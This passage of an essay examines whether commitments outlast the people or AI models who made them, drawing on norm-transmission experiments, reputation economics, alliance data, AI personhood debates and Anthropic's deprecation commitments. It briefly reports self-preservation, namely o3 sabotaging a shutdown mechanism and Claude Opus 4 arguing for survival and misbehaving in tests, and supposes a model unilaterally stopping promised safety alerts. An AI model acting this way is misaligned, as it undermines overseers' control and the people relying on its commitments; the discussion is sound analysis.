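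Overlap therefore allows cooperation but does not make it likely. Participants in laboratory experiments have a few minutes to work out what their successors will do, while a new trustee has colleagues who can tell her what the trust expects.

### Traditions that newcomers learn

New members may also keep up a practice simply because everyone around them does. Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell (1961) tested how long a practice can last this way when nobody has any other reason to follow it.

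Jacobs and Campbell's experiment used an optical illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room appears to move. People who watched it alone reported an average movement of about four inches. Jacobs and Campbell put participants into groups of two to four with accomplices who claimed to see it move about 15 or 16 inches. After each round of thirty judgements, a new participant replaced the person who had been there longest. The accomplices left first, until only real participants remained.

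The first real participants gave estimates close to those of the accomplices. Their successors' estimates gradually fell towards those people give when alone, but some exaggeration remained for four or five replacements after the last accomplice left. By then, people were sincerely passing on a false belief they had learned from others who also believed it.

The decline matters as much as the survival, because a group that loses a little of its tradition with each newcomer will eventually lose all of it, and a group may go through many more than five replacements during a thirty-year loan. Mark MacNeil and Muzafer Sherif (1976) repeated the experiment with norms that departed to different degrees from what people naturally see, and the more arbitrary norms faded faster. This suggests that a trust can more easily pass on a promise whose point newcomers can see for themselves. A promise to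 maintain a breakwater has an obvious purpose for as long as the breakwater stands, but newcomers may mistake a yearly payment to the heirs of a forgotten landowner for a clerical error.

Lynne Zucker (1977) used the same illusion in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence* to test whether the social setting affects how well people pass on a norm. She kept the task the same but described it to participants in three different ways. Some heard only that they would be judging the light with another person. Others heard that they were joining a model organisation whose work continued as its members came and went. In the third version, the organisation also had an office, and the more experienced participant held the title of "Light Operator". Zucker then tracked the exaggerated estimates through three generations of participants.

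The estimates faded most when participants thought they were dealing only with another individual. They lasted longer when participants thought they were in an organisation, and longest when the estimates came from someone who held an office in it. Further experiments showed the same ranking for whether people kept to the estimates without being pressed and whether they resisted a later attempt to change their minds. The office-holder's effect was due to the title alone, since the office-holder knew no more about the light than anyone else.

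In a later review, Zucker (1987) wrote that a practice is institutional when people experience it as a rule that exists outside themselves and it is part of a formal structure that isn't tied to particular people or situations. This may explain the result. A participant who hears an estimate from the Light Operator, rather than from just another person, learns how the job is done as well as what that person saw. Similarly, a new treasurer who finds the loan payments on a list of the treasurer's duties has less reason to ask whether her predecessor was right to make them.

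Zucker's participants had nothing at stake. They may also have taken the references to organisations and offices as a hint that the experimenter wanted consistent answers. A board that must find the money for dredging has a strong motive to question the commitment it inherited, and neither experiment tested whether a norm would survive such a motive.

Data from companies support the broader idea that organisations keep their character while their people change. In *Set in Stone*, Li, Liu and colleagues used one of the largest datasets on corporate culture to separate firms' values and norms from the preferences of the people inside them. Strong cultures tended to stay strong over the following decade, and weak ones tended to stay weak. Stable differences between firms explained most of the variation. Li and colleagues trace these differences to the period around each firm's founding, and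 partly to its founders' backgrounds. This is evidence that norms last, but the lasting norms could include breaking promises.

### A name worth more than cheating

Members may also keep a promise they don't care about because breaking it would damage something they own, such as a reputation. The economist David Kreps explained how a reputation can have this effect even if each member benefits from it only briefly.

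Kreps (1990), as summarised in study notes, starts with a game in which a buyer decides whether to trust a seller, and a trusted seller decides whether to honour or abuse that trust. Suppose a boatyard's customers pay in advance. If they trust the owner, he earns 10 in a season by building good boats or 15 by building bad ones, and if they don't, he earns nothing. An owner who planned to stay for decades would build good boats, because one bad season would drive the customers away. An owner who planned to retire after one season would cheat, so customers who knew his plan would never pay in advance.

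Kreps's solution was to separate the reputation from the person. The owner buys the yard's name for a price, p, at the start of the season. If she builds good boats, she can sell the name for the same price at the end, but if she cheats, it becomes worthless. Honest work leaves her with 10 − p + p = 10, and cheating leaves her with 15 − p, so she does at least as well by being honest whenever the name is worth 5 or more. This holds even if she never meets next year's customers, because she still needs a buyer for the name.

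The same reasoning can protect an old promise. Suppose an earlier owner promised free repairs for life to everyone who bought a boat in 1990. The present owner didn't make this promise, but the repairs will cost her 3. If refusing would lower the price of the business's name by 4, she will do the repairs. If few people would hear of the refusal, or if new customers wouldn't care, she will refuse. Reputation thus protects a port authority's bank better than it protects a fishing village, because other banks notice when a borrower defaults.

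The argument also requires that the yard have no known last season. Each buyer pays for the name because she expects to sell it to another. If everyone knew which season would be the last, the final owner would cheat, so customers would stop trusting the yard and nobody would pay for its name the season before.

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models a market in which a firm's name is its only asset, some owners are better at the work than others, and customers can't see when the owner changes. Good names have a price, but there is no equilibrium in which only good owners buy them, because a name that guaranteed a good owner would be just as tempting to a bad one. An old name can give its new owner a reason to behave well, but customers can't rely on it as proof that she is as able as the previous owner.

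Economists disagree about whether trade in names is good for anyone. Tadelis (2001) argued that concern for one's career stops being a reason to work hard as retirement approaches, but that a market for names can restore the incentive by giving retiring owners something to sell. Filipovich (2000) studied economies with a limited number of generations and found that trade in names didn't improve outcomes and could make them worse. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, found a drawback even without a final generation. Owners who can sell a trademark collect the full value of their reputation when they leave, but earn less extra for good work while they are active. If people prefer money sooner rather than later, everyone is worse off than if trademarks couldn't be sold.

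The theory fits companies better than public bodies. Shareholders can sell at a price that reflects the firm's reputation, so even those about to leave have a reason to protect it. Members of a port authority's board can't sell their seats, so they benefit from its reputation only indirectly, through cheaper loans to the authority while they are in office and perhaps through their own standing afterwards.

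### Rules that make it costly to break a promise

An institution can also make it hard for any single ruler or board to break a promise. The standard historical example is England after the revolution of 1688, which North and Weingast (1989) analysed in *Constitutions and Commitment* as a solution to the problem of lending to a king.

Earlier kings had forced subjects to lend to them and repaid them late or not at all. In 1672 Charles II suspended payments on much of what he owed London's bankers. No court could make him pay, and a successor who promised to behave better could have suspended payments too. After 1688 the crown could no longer raise taxes or set aside laws without Parliament, and from 1701 it could no longer dismiss judges at will. The winners of the revolution designed the new arrangements to secure property and end confiscation.

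From then on, a lender needed only one body with both the power and a reason to block a law that would cheat her. She didn't have to trust the king's character or guess who would be king in twenty years. *Constitutions and Commitment* cites the capital markets as evidence that this worked. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, so people were willing to lend it far more than before.

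The main criticism is that the power to block a default doesn't protect lenders if those who hold it also want to default. *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* makes this argument with evidence from eighteenth-century England and France. Landowners paid much of the tax that serviced the debt, while owners of capital held the debt, so a Parliament controlled by landowners could have been as dangerous to lenders as a king. Whether extra veto points made promises more credible therefore depended on which interests controlled them, on alliances between groups that cared about different issues, and on who managed the debt.

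A second criticism concerns timing. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that Britain's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after the revolution and rose and fell with its wars. Other historians think the most important reforms came before 1688. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* examines whether the settlement changed the course of politics or only summed up earlier changes. It defends the revolution's importance but credits a partly different set of reforms from those North and Weingast emphasised.

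The dispute over dates matters to historians of England, but the criticism about interests applies to any institution. If the port authority's rules require an audit committee to approve breaking any contract, and the committee consists of householders who would pay the levy, the village has gained little. The village would be safer if approval had to come from people who don't pay the levy, or from a village representative.

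### Alliances after a change of leaders

Military alliances provide extensive evidence about promises that outlast the people who made them. In *Premature Alliance Termination*, Leeds and Savun (2006) collected data on how 304 bilateral alliances signed between 1816 and 1989 ended.

| How the alliance ended | Share of alliances |
|---|---|
| One side violated it | 34% |
| The members replaced it with a new agreement | 25% |
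| It had served its purpose and lapsed on schedule | 16% |
| A member lost its independence | 11% |

Violation was the most common way for an alliance to end, but most alliances did not end that way. Leeds and Savun found that states were more likely to end an alliance early when a member's power or political system had changed, the outside threat had changed, or a member had found new allies. Democracies seemed less likely to violate their agreements.

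That last finding is surprising, because democracies replace their leaders so often. Alexis de Tocqueville feared that this would make them bad at foreign policy, as Rice University's *New Rice book* recalls. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, tested this concern on alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. They looked for changes of leader that also changed the leader's *supporting coalition*, the groups in society that keep a leader in power. When a leader hands over to a party colleague with the same voters, the coalition usually stays the same.

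A new coalition behind the leader made non-democracies more likely to break an alliance before its scheduled end, but had no such effect in democracies. Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura (2016), in *Measuring change in source of leader support*, examined all countries with more than 500,000 people from 1919 to 2008 and found that coalitions changed more often in democracies, so the difference isn't due to democracies having fewer such changes.

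Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the test from alliances to UN General Assembly votes, economic sanctions and trade, using data through 2018. Democracies were at least as consistent as other states in all four areas, and often more so. Trade was the exception to the larger pattern, since new coalitions brought policy changes in democracies and other states alike. The sanctions results also depend on whether the data include the United States, which imposes many sanctions and rarely changes course. In the interview *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, Mattes (2023) said that a change of coalition had little visible effect on sanctions until the two researchers left the United States out.

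Mattes gave two reasons why democracies are so steady. One is that successive leaders who each need about half the voters will probably share many supporters. An oligarchy's ruler may need only 5 per cent of the population, and the next ruler can depend on an entirely different 5 per cent. Because the overlap in a democracy is among the leaders' supporters, it can survive an election that replaces a whole cabinet.

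Second, other bodies can obstruct a leader who wants to change course. A South African court ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the country stayed in. In Donald Trump's first term, Congress voted overwhelmingly in support of NATO and stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia. President Rodrigo Duterte wanted to move the Philippines away from the United States, but he achieved little because Philippine officials were so used to the American alliance.

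These studies measure whether a treaty stays in force, and keeping a treaty in force is easier than fighting for an ally. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch's *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004) examined what happened when wars broke out and found that democracies were less likely than other states to join on their allies' side. A new government may leave a treaty in place because nobody is asking it to do anything. Democracies may also be more careful about which alliances they sign, in which case their record partly reflects promises that were easier to keep.

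Mattes warned that the pattern may not last. Elections could disrupt foreign policy much more if voters become so polarised that successive governments share few supporters, or if a government mainly wants to undo what the other side did. A democracy that excludes voters and weakens its courts would lose both sources of stability.

### When everyone leaves at once

Suppose all four trustees of the harbour trust resign at once and four strangers replace them. If the old trustees had known the date in advance, their cooperation would have unravelled before they left. The strangers can create a new overlap by staggering their own departures. The first United States Senate did this in 1789. Its members had all taken office at about the same time, so they drew lots to decide whose terms would end after two, four or six years, and a third of the seats have come up for election every two years since.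 Staggering gives the new trustees a reason to cooperate with one another, but it doesn't give them a reason to include the old loan in that cooperation.

A tradition that passes from person to person also disappears if everyone is replaced at once. If Jacobs and Campbell had brought in an entirely new group, nobody in it would have heard that the light moved 15 inches. Zucker made transmission more reliable by introducing an office, but her participants still heard the estimates from someone in the room. She didn't test whether a norm attached to an office would pass to a successor who never met the previous holder.

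Real institutions rarely face that test, because replacing everyone at the top usually leaves other people in place. The Dutch water board elects its whole assembly at once and still pays interest on the bond of 1648, presumably because staff who know about the bond keep their jobs. Similarly, if the trust's bookkeeper stays, she can tell the strangers about the loan, so they don't have to rely on the files alone.

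An institution's reputation can survive a complete change of people if the newcomers profit from the old name. A boatyard could get a new owner every season, and each owner would need to know nothing about her predecessors except what their name is worth. The reputation is at greater risk when customers can see the change, because they may judge the new owner afresh. She then has less to lose by breaking an old promise. The name can still keep its value if customers think that only someone who meant to look after it would have paid so much for it.

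Outside enforcement doesn't depend on who the trustees are, because a court that could order the old trustees to pay can order the new ones to as soon as they arrive. It fails only when the enforcers are replaced too, as in Russia, where the Bolsheviks had replaced the courts and the legislature as well as the government by the time they cancelled the tsar's debts. A lender who fears that all the trustees could be replaced at once should therefore care less about how the trust chooses them than about whether the same event could also remove the judges.

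## Whether an AI developer and its successive models could be one agent

The harbour trust's lender feared that all the trustees might leave on the same day. AI developers routinely replace their models in roughly this way, while their staff join and leave a few at a time.

To make a new model, a developer usually trains new weights (the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds) and reuses some of the old model's data, training methods and governing documents, which describe how its models should behave. It then moves its customers to the new model and retires the old one.

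Suppose a developer called Larch runs a model, Larch-1, that checks prescriptions for a hospital. In 2026 Larch promises that for ten years, whichever model does this work will alert a pharmacist before it changes a dose. Larch-2 replaces Larch-1 in 2028, and the alerts stop in 2030. Who broke the promise depends partly on whether Larch and its models are one agent, several agents, or a single agent, Larch, that uses the models as equipment.

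### List's parallel between groups and machines

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List argues that organised groups and AI systems have the same basic make-up. Both can represent the world and act on those representations to pursue goals, which is all that he and Pettit require of an agent. Their hardware differs, being biological in a human, electronic in a robot and social in a company. He suggests regarding a company as a special kind of AI system whose hardware is made up of people.

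The parallel extends to responsibility. List would hold an AI system responsible if it met conditions of moral judgement, information and control similar to those Pettit sets for companies. In 2021 he thought existing systems fell short, but saw no reason in principle why a machine could not qualify. He proposed that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings, such as medicine, only if the systems meet these conditions or a legal representative takes full responsibility for them.

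In a footnote he concedes that the two cases differ. People make up a group, so its attitudes depend on theirs at every moment, but they only cause an AI system to have its attitudes, as parents influence an adult child. Larch's engineers are therefore part of Larch but not of Larch-1.

Da Silva, in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, uses this difference to argue against the proposal. A company's members are natural candidates to bear its liabilities, because the company consists of them and some of them agreed to answer for it. Nobody has that relation to an AI system, so making someone pay for its mistakes is unfair unless the ordinary rules for companies already make that person liable. And if the system can't own anything, its developer will have to hold the money for compensation, which is "straightforward corporate responsibility". Da Silva also thinks that requiring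 machines to be capable of moral judgement would keep useful ones off the market. A diagnostic system that makes fewer errors than doctors may be worth having even without that ability, and no-fault insurance could compensate the patients it harms.

Both authors are mainly concerned with accidents, where perhaps nobody agreed in advance to answer for the harm. Da Silva's argument is even stronger for promises, because someone did agree to keep them. Larch signed the hospital's contract, so Larch clearly owes the hospital what it promised, whether or not Larch-2 is an agent.

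List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, asks the more basic question of whether a machine can choose anything. He counts a system as having free will if it acts on beliefs and goals, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through those beliefs and goals. A system shows evidence of this if treating it as a chooser explains its behaviour clearly better than any simpler description does. A chess computer fails this test, because a rule that assigns a move to each position explains its play just as well. A more complex system could pass even if its algorithms are deterministic, because choices and circuits belong to different levels of description. List doesn't argue that any current system passes, and he says that free will in this sense is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility.

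He also says that the free will would belong to the whole system and not to the computer it runs on. This seems to imply that moving Larch-1 to new chips would leave it the same agent, though List doesn't discuss replacement. The same reasoning doesn't apply to training new weights, which changes the beliefs and goals that made the system an agent.

In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) objects that this debate, including List's contribution, treats agency mainly as a moral matter. Fourie classifies agents as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. A company is a conventional example of a collective, legal, non-human agent. An AI system whose acts could create legal rights and duties would be an individual, legal, non-human agent, which Fourie calls controversial. The law could grant this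 status without deciding whether the system is a moral agent. Fourie would add the system's responsibility to that of its developers and owners, not replace theirs.

The typology has no obvious place for a series of models. Larch-1 and Larch-2 could be two individuals, parts of one collective, or no agents at all, depending on where one draws the boundary. The boundary could include the developer alone, the developer and the models that hold positions within it, the models alone, or a new legal body that AIs run.

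Earlier theories of groups suggest four tests for each candidate. Pettit would ask whether it reasons from a common record. The other tests are whether its structure survives the replacement of its parts, whether its later values descend from its earlier ones (in Collins's sense) and it endorses what it has inherited, and whether it can answer for a breach. Neither List nor Fourie applies these tests to successive models, so most of the answers below are inferences from theories developed for other purposes.

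### The developer and its tools

On the simplest view, the promise is Larch's and the models are equipment. Chesterman (2026) defends a view of this kind in *From Slaves to Synths?*. He argues that the analogy with companies fails because a company is a collection of people and its decisions can be traced to them, whereas an AI system is an artefact whose behaviour may puzzle even its makers. Software already makes trades and enters contracts without being a legal person, and the law treats its errors as those of the user or principal, "just as a pen's mis-stroke binds the author".

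Chesterman thinks that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none should for now. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, which owns nothing. Larch could similarly tell the hospital to take up the missing alerts with Larch-2.

Larch passes the four tests as well as any other company does. It has contracts and minutes to reason from, and its offices survive turnover. Its policies develop through its own procedures, and the hospital can sue it. Replacing Larch-1 doesn't affect the promise, just as a new pump didn't affect the water board's debts.

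But a pump doesn't have to interpret anything. Suppose a doctor prescribes one tablet a day and Larch-2 changes this to half a tablet twice a day. Someone or something has to decide whether that counts as changing the dose. If nobody at Larch considered the question, the model's answer determines how the company carries out its promise. A defender of the tool view can say that Larch chose to rely on its equipment and so adopts whatever the equipment produces. That is a fair rule for deciding who pays, but it leaves out the model's part in how the company now reaches its judgements.

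### Models in the company's offices

One could instead treat "prescription checker" as an office at Larch, which Larch-1 held until 2028 and Larch-2 has held since. French's decision structure lists positions and rules, and the idea of a position doesn't require a human to fill it. One theme of *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, the Institute for Ethics in AI's Oxford workshop in July 2025, was whether AI systems could be members of group agents and how this might affect a group's obligations.

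Pettit requires members to go along knowingly with what the organisation demands. Larch-2 might do something close to this if it can take the hospital's contract as a premise and work out that half a tablet twice a day needs an alert. Philosophers would dispute whether it *knows* what it is doing. Unlike a human employee, it also can't resign, so by Pettit's standards it would be a member only in a weaker sense.

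The office partly solves the problem of wholesale replacement, because Larch can write the promise into the checker's duties and give those duties to every model that takes the job. But Larch-1 has gone, so Larch-2 has no experienced colleague to learn from, as the newcomers in Zucker's experiment did. Whatever the written duties leave out is lost unless people restore it. For example, an engineer who worked on the 2026 contract can test Larch-2 against it and notice that the new model treats split doses differently. At Larch, therefore, only the staff overlap in the way that keeps cooperation going among trustees.

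Whether Larch's models are tools or office-holders also affects what Larch owes. Suppose Larch-1 tells the hospital in a chat that the promise also covers its new clinic. If the model is a tool, like a pen, the mistake is Larch's own, and Larch may have to honor it. If the model holds an office, Larch can reply that a prescription checker has no authority to extend contracts, just as the rowing club could say that its treasurer had no authority to borrow so much. A developer might therefore prefer to call its models staff when they promise too much and tools when someone asks whether they have any standing of their own. The hospital should ask for a written list of what the model may agree to.

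Fourie points out that employees remain separate legal agents while they act in company roles. An employee who falsified the alerts could be sued or imprisoned, and could also cost Larch money. Nothing comparable can currently happen to Larch-2, so on this view the developer still answers for every breach.

### The models as an agent of their own

People often speak of a product line as one long-lived individual, for example by saying that Larch has become better at chemistry. On this view, Larch-1 and Larch-2 are stages of one agent, and the developer is its maker or guardian.

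A common record is hard to find here. Copies of Larch-1 hold thousands of conversations at once, and no procedure combines what they say into a single judgement. List considers whether a language model gives inconsistent answers to different users, which would count against its having stable beliefs, and treats this as largely an empirical question. But even if Larch-1 were perfectly consistent, Larch-2 could not reason from its decisions unless someone put them into Larch-2's training or instructions. If Larch-1 ruled in 2027 that split doses need an alert, Larch-2 may never come across the ruling.

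The line of models also can't choose its next member, just as Hobbes's elected king couldn't name an heir. The developer, which is outside the line, makes that choice. This creates a problem for descent too, because Collins requires that an institution's existing procedures allow each step in its growth. If Larch-2's values closely resemble Larch-1's because the same engineers used the same documents, the descent runs through the company. A developer can strengthen the link between models by having the old one write or grade training examples for the new one. Some values would then pass from model to model, but the developer would still decide which examples to keep, and training would also produce the new model's endorsement of those values.

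*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt added that the machine held the only copy of the model, which would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies, but the added words may simply have made shutdown sound more serious. The result also concerns copies with the same weights, so it gives no reason to think that a model would treat its successor's survival or promises as its own.

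The line of models would also fail the last test, since it has no money and the hospital couldn't sue it. It would do better if each model read a shared list of past undertakings, changed the list only by a fixed procedure, and could draw on funds set aside to honour them, but setting up these arrangements would amount to founding an institution.

### A company that AIs run

Arbel and colleagues propose creating such institutions by law. They begin with a story set in 2030, in which someone lets an AI assistant speed up their slow home internet connection. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself and enlists models from other companies. Three months later the FBI calls, because the household's traffic has been passing through a defence contractor's network. Some of the models no longer exist, and nobody can say which one was at fault.

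They separate two tasks for the law in a case like this. *Thin identity* means tracing an AI's action to a human who may be liable. *Thick identity* means picking out a lasting agent with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or penalise the agent itself. The second task matters because owners can't supervise everything their AIs do, and a penalty deters an agent only if it bears on the agent's goals.

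Their solution is the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a legal person that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans own it and AIs run it. A public registry lists its owners, who would normally risk only what they had invested.

An AI manager holds the A-corp's master key, a secret code that produces digital signatures. An act counts as the A-corp's only if it carries a valid certificate based on that key. The manager can issue narrower permissions to other AIs, so that one may inspect network settings and another may spend up to $100. The registry lets a bank or supplier check within moments whether a permission covers a proposed transaction, and a transaction outside its limits fails. With such a registry, the rowing club's bank would not have needed to read the club's rules. If a permission covers an act, the A-corp can't plead that a subordinate went too far, because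 the law doesn't recognise the subordinate.

Property is supposed to give this changing collection of AIs stable goals. Whatever its goals, an AI can do little without money and computing power, and the A-corp holds both. If a manager gives wide powers to an AI with different goals, that AI will spend the money on those goals. The manager therefore has reason to share full control only with AIs that have the same goals as it does, and to give the others narrow tasks. In one of the article's examples, an AI whose task is to book a flight to Istanbul holds the key, and another AI wants to book a flight to Copenhagen. The first might let the second only compare the prices of cars to the airport until it has reason to trust it with more.

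Managers will sometimes misjudge whom to trust. An A-corp whose managers pull in different directions will waste money until it can't buy the computing power to run them, and it will close. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like agents with coherent goals. Their argument requires only that the AIs act as if they were pursuing goals, so it doesn't depend on how many AIs an A-corp contains or whether they have real desires. This is a prediction, because the registry and the A-corps don't exist yet. It also assumes competition, so an A-corp with a rich owner or no rivals could remain incoherent for a long time.

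Suppose an A-corp had signed the hospital's contract in 2026 with Larch-1 as its manager, and Larch-2 had received the key in 2028. The A-corp would keep the contract and the bank account. Arbel and colleagues say that commitments an AI makes through an A-corp last as long as the A-corp does. Larch-2 would also inherit a signed log of every authorised act, which is more complete than most boards' minutes. But the log might not show why the A-corp authorised each act, and nothing would make Larch-2 reason from it. On descent, an A-corp is the only one of the four candidates in which the AIs could choose their own successors. If the owners installed Larch-2 because Larch had retired Larch-1, the change would again come from outside.

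Stable goals also don't guarantee kept promises. A manager intent on profit would send the alerts only as long as stopping them was likely to lose more in damages and business than it saved, just as the boatyard's owner honoured old guarantees to protect the value of its name. Even a long record of kept promises might be misleading. Arbel and colleagues consider the worry that an AI could behave well only until it had enough resources to pursue harmful aims, and that A-corps would help it collect them. They answer that courts could at least seize these resources, and that an AI with a legal way to prosper has less reason to break the law.

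They admit that owners might take the money out as dividends and close the A-corp, but they rely on existing rules that let courts pursue owners who commit fraud or leave a company with too little capital. Such evasion worries Chesterman, but he accepts that the law could create corporate structures for AI systems if any limits on liability were transparent and subject to the usual rules. An A-corp with named owners and ample funds comes close to what he would allow. In Fourie's typology it would probably belong in the conventional category, with ordinary companies rather than individual AI systems.

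| Candidate | Reasons from a common record? | Structure survives replacement? | Values descend, with endorsement? | Can answer for a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | yes | yes | yes, as in other companies | yes |
| The developer with models in its offices | yes, if each new model receives the record | yes, with help from overlapping staff | the company's do, but a model's come from training | yes, through the company |
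| The successive models alone | only if the developer supplies one | no | doubtful, because changes come from outside | no |
| An A-corp | it has one, but managers may ignore it | yes, by law | possibly, if the AIs choose their successors | yes, up to the value of its assets |

By these tests, the developer and its models can form one agent, as a company and its departments do, if the models work inside the company's structure. The agent's continuity comes almost entirely from the company.

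### What a model can add to a promise

One could object that the models contribute nothing, because the developer writes the successor's values. If Larch can train Larch-2 either to care about the alerts or to ignore them, then Larch-2's acceptance of the promise only repeats Larch's word and doesn't make the promise any more reliable.

List could reply with the comparison to parents, who shape their children but don't answer for what those children do as adults. He could also draw on the philosopher Kendy Hess, whom he cites on the worry that companies are "puppets, dancing on strings controlled by external forces". Hess answers that a company can act on its own reasons wherever its procedures came from, and one could say the same of a model. Collins and de Haan's cases of manipulated groups partly support this, since an organisation with imposed values can still be responsible if it keeps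 enough discretion.

These replies may show that Larch-2 is an agent, but not that its agreement gives the hospital any extra security. Larch can retrain a model that disagrees with it or replace that model with a more obliging one, which parents can't do with a grown child.

A better reply is that nobody fully controls a model's values. According to Arbel and colleagues, a model's goals emerge from its original training data, rewards for good conduct, rewards for completing tasks, and the instructions and circumstances it meets in use. Larch may sincerely intend to keep its promise and still produce a model that skips alerts when the pharmacy is busy. If Larch tests Larch-2 and finds that it sends the alerts even under pressure, the hospital gains evidence of the model's behavior that Larch's signed promise couldn't provide.

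This reply is right that the model affects whether Larch keeps its promise, but that doesn't make the model owe the alerts too. The reply is also awkward for developers, because the less control Larch has over its models' values, the more those values matter to the hospital and the less the hospital can rely on Larch's promise.

### A model that disagrees

Suppose Larch-2 is more accurate than the pharmacists and finds evidence in its records that the alerts now do harm, because pharmacists often reverse correct changes. It concludes that it should stop sending the alerts.

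On the tool view, this is a fault for Larch to correct. On the office view, Larch-2 is like a port authority member who thinks the dredging promise was a mistake. It can give its reasons to someone at Larch, who can ask the hospital to release the company from the promise, but it should keep sending alerts until the hospital agrees. An A-corp's manager would be freer in practice, since it could stop the alerts and pay damages. The model cannot cancel the promise on any of these views, because the claim belongs to the hospital.

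Larch could also train Larch-2 to agree with the promise, which might prevent a breach but could stop the model from warning that the alerts were hurting patients. It would be safer to train the model to keep sending the alerts and to give it a way to object. There will be exceptions, as there are for people. If a patient would die waiting for a pharmacist, a decent employee would act first and explain afterwards, and Larch should agree with the hospital in advance on what its models should do in such a case.

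### Two families of models

Larch also sells a cheaper family of models called Wren, which a separate team trains on different data. In 2029 Larch moves the hospital's work from Larch-2 to Wren-3.

The promise covered whichever model did the checking, so Larch still owes the alerts, and Wren-3 takes over the checker's duties along with the job. If the promise belonged to the line of Larch models, the developer could escape it by switching to another family. No customer would accept that, which is a strong reason not to treat a line of models as the agent. An A-corp avoids the problem because its identity depends on registration and keys, so it could employ models from both families and from other companies.

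The promise is harder to keep across different model families. The Wren team may never have heard of the hospital, and a test that works for one family may miss the other's faults. Larch needs someone who can tell both teams what the company has promised.

### Weights that escape

If Larch publishes the weights of Larch-1, a clinic abroad can run its own copy. That copy may alert the clinic's pharmacist out of the same trained habit, but the clinic has no contract with Larch, so Larch has no obligation to it and the clinic can't complain if the alerts stop. The same is true if thieves take the weights, though Larch might then owe its customers something for careless security.

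If the weights were the party that promised, every copy in the world would owe alerts to the hospital, even copies with no connection to it, which is absurd. The copies would also raise the problem of the divided climbing club on a larger scale, since they can't all be identical to the one original.

Arbel and colleagues compare stolen weights to DNA in a test tube, because the weights do nothing until someone pays to run them. They think sellers of computing power would prefer customers with an A-corp, whom they could sue for payment. But they doubt that voluntary adoption would be enough, since some sellers prefer not to ask questions, and they want the law to eventually require registration for AIs that act in public. Even that requirement wouldn't stop a thief who owned enough computers. For an A-corp's creditors, theft of the master key could be worse than theft of the weights, because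 whoever holds the key can spend the money that backs the A-corp's promises.

### A developer bought or dissolved

If another company buys all of Larch's shares, Larch still exists and still owes the alerts, even if the new owner retires every Larch model and uses its own. The hospital is worse off if the buyer takes only the weights and hires the engineers. The buyer then has the means to provide the alerts, but what is left of Larch still owes them unless the hospital agrees otherwise. The hospital can protect itself with a contract term that lets Larch sell the weights only to a buyer who takes on the promise.

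If Larch goes bankrupt, a liquidator may pay the hospital some compensation, but nobody will have a duty to train a Larch-3 that sends alerts. The hospital might still have a copy of Larch-2 on its own machines, and that copy could keep alerting pharmacists for years, even though no party that owed the alerts would still exist.

An A-corp that held the contract could outlast Larch by buying computing power elsewhere and using another developer's models. If the A-corp dissolved, Arbel and colleagues would consider it to have ended, even if the weights of every model it had used still existed.

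## Whether commitments carry over from one AI model to the next

Larch's hospital had a signed contract, so it knew whom to sue whichever model was checking its prescriptions. AI developers also make promises without a contract. They may promise the public not to build a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, or promise a model that they will keep its weights after retiring it. A model can also make promises, either as part of its job or, in some proposals, on its own behalf in return for payment.

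| Undertaking | Who must keep it after the next model's release |
|---|---|
| A developer's promise to the public | The developer |
| A developer's promise to one of its models | The developer, even though the model has retired |
| A model's undertaking to a customer, within its authority | The developer, through whichever model now does the work |
| A model's undertaking on its own account | Nobody, unless the old model still runs or the new one takes the undertaking on |

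The last case is the difficult one, because the old model was the only party that promised.

### What Anthropic promised its retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of any model it used heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model it retires, record its preferences about future models, and store that record with the weights.

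Some users prefer particular old models, and researchers can still learn from them. Anthropic's most speculative reason was that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. It was also worried about safety because, in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It resorted to misconduct when the scenario left it no other option.

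Anthropic records its models' preferences but did not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page.

Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says paying users can still talk to the model and developers can apply for access. Opus 3 had asked for a way to share its "musings and reflections", so the company gave it a newsletter for at least three months. Staff review and post its weekly essays but don't edit them. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for other models. Opus 3 also said it hoped its "spark" would endure in later models, but no later model has to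 resemble it or honour anything it said.

It is unclear to whom Anthropic owes these commitments, because the company says it doesn't know whether its models have moral status. Even if they have none, the promise to keep the weights can still be made to the users and researchers who value the old models. Either way, the obligation is Anthropic's, and the next Claude model owes Opus 3 nothing. The promise is also more fragile than the Lekdijk bond, because it lasts only as long as the company does. A buyer who took over the weights after Anthropic closed might not have to keep them.

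Anthropic could use a retired model's stored weights to run it again and ask it to release the company from a promise, which is impossible with a dead creditor. But the company would control everything the model knew about the request, so the model's consent would mean little unless it had some reason to believe what the company told it.

### The promise to pause

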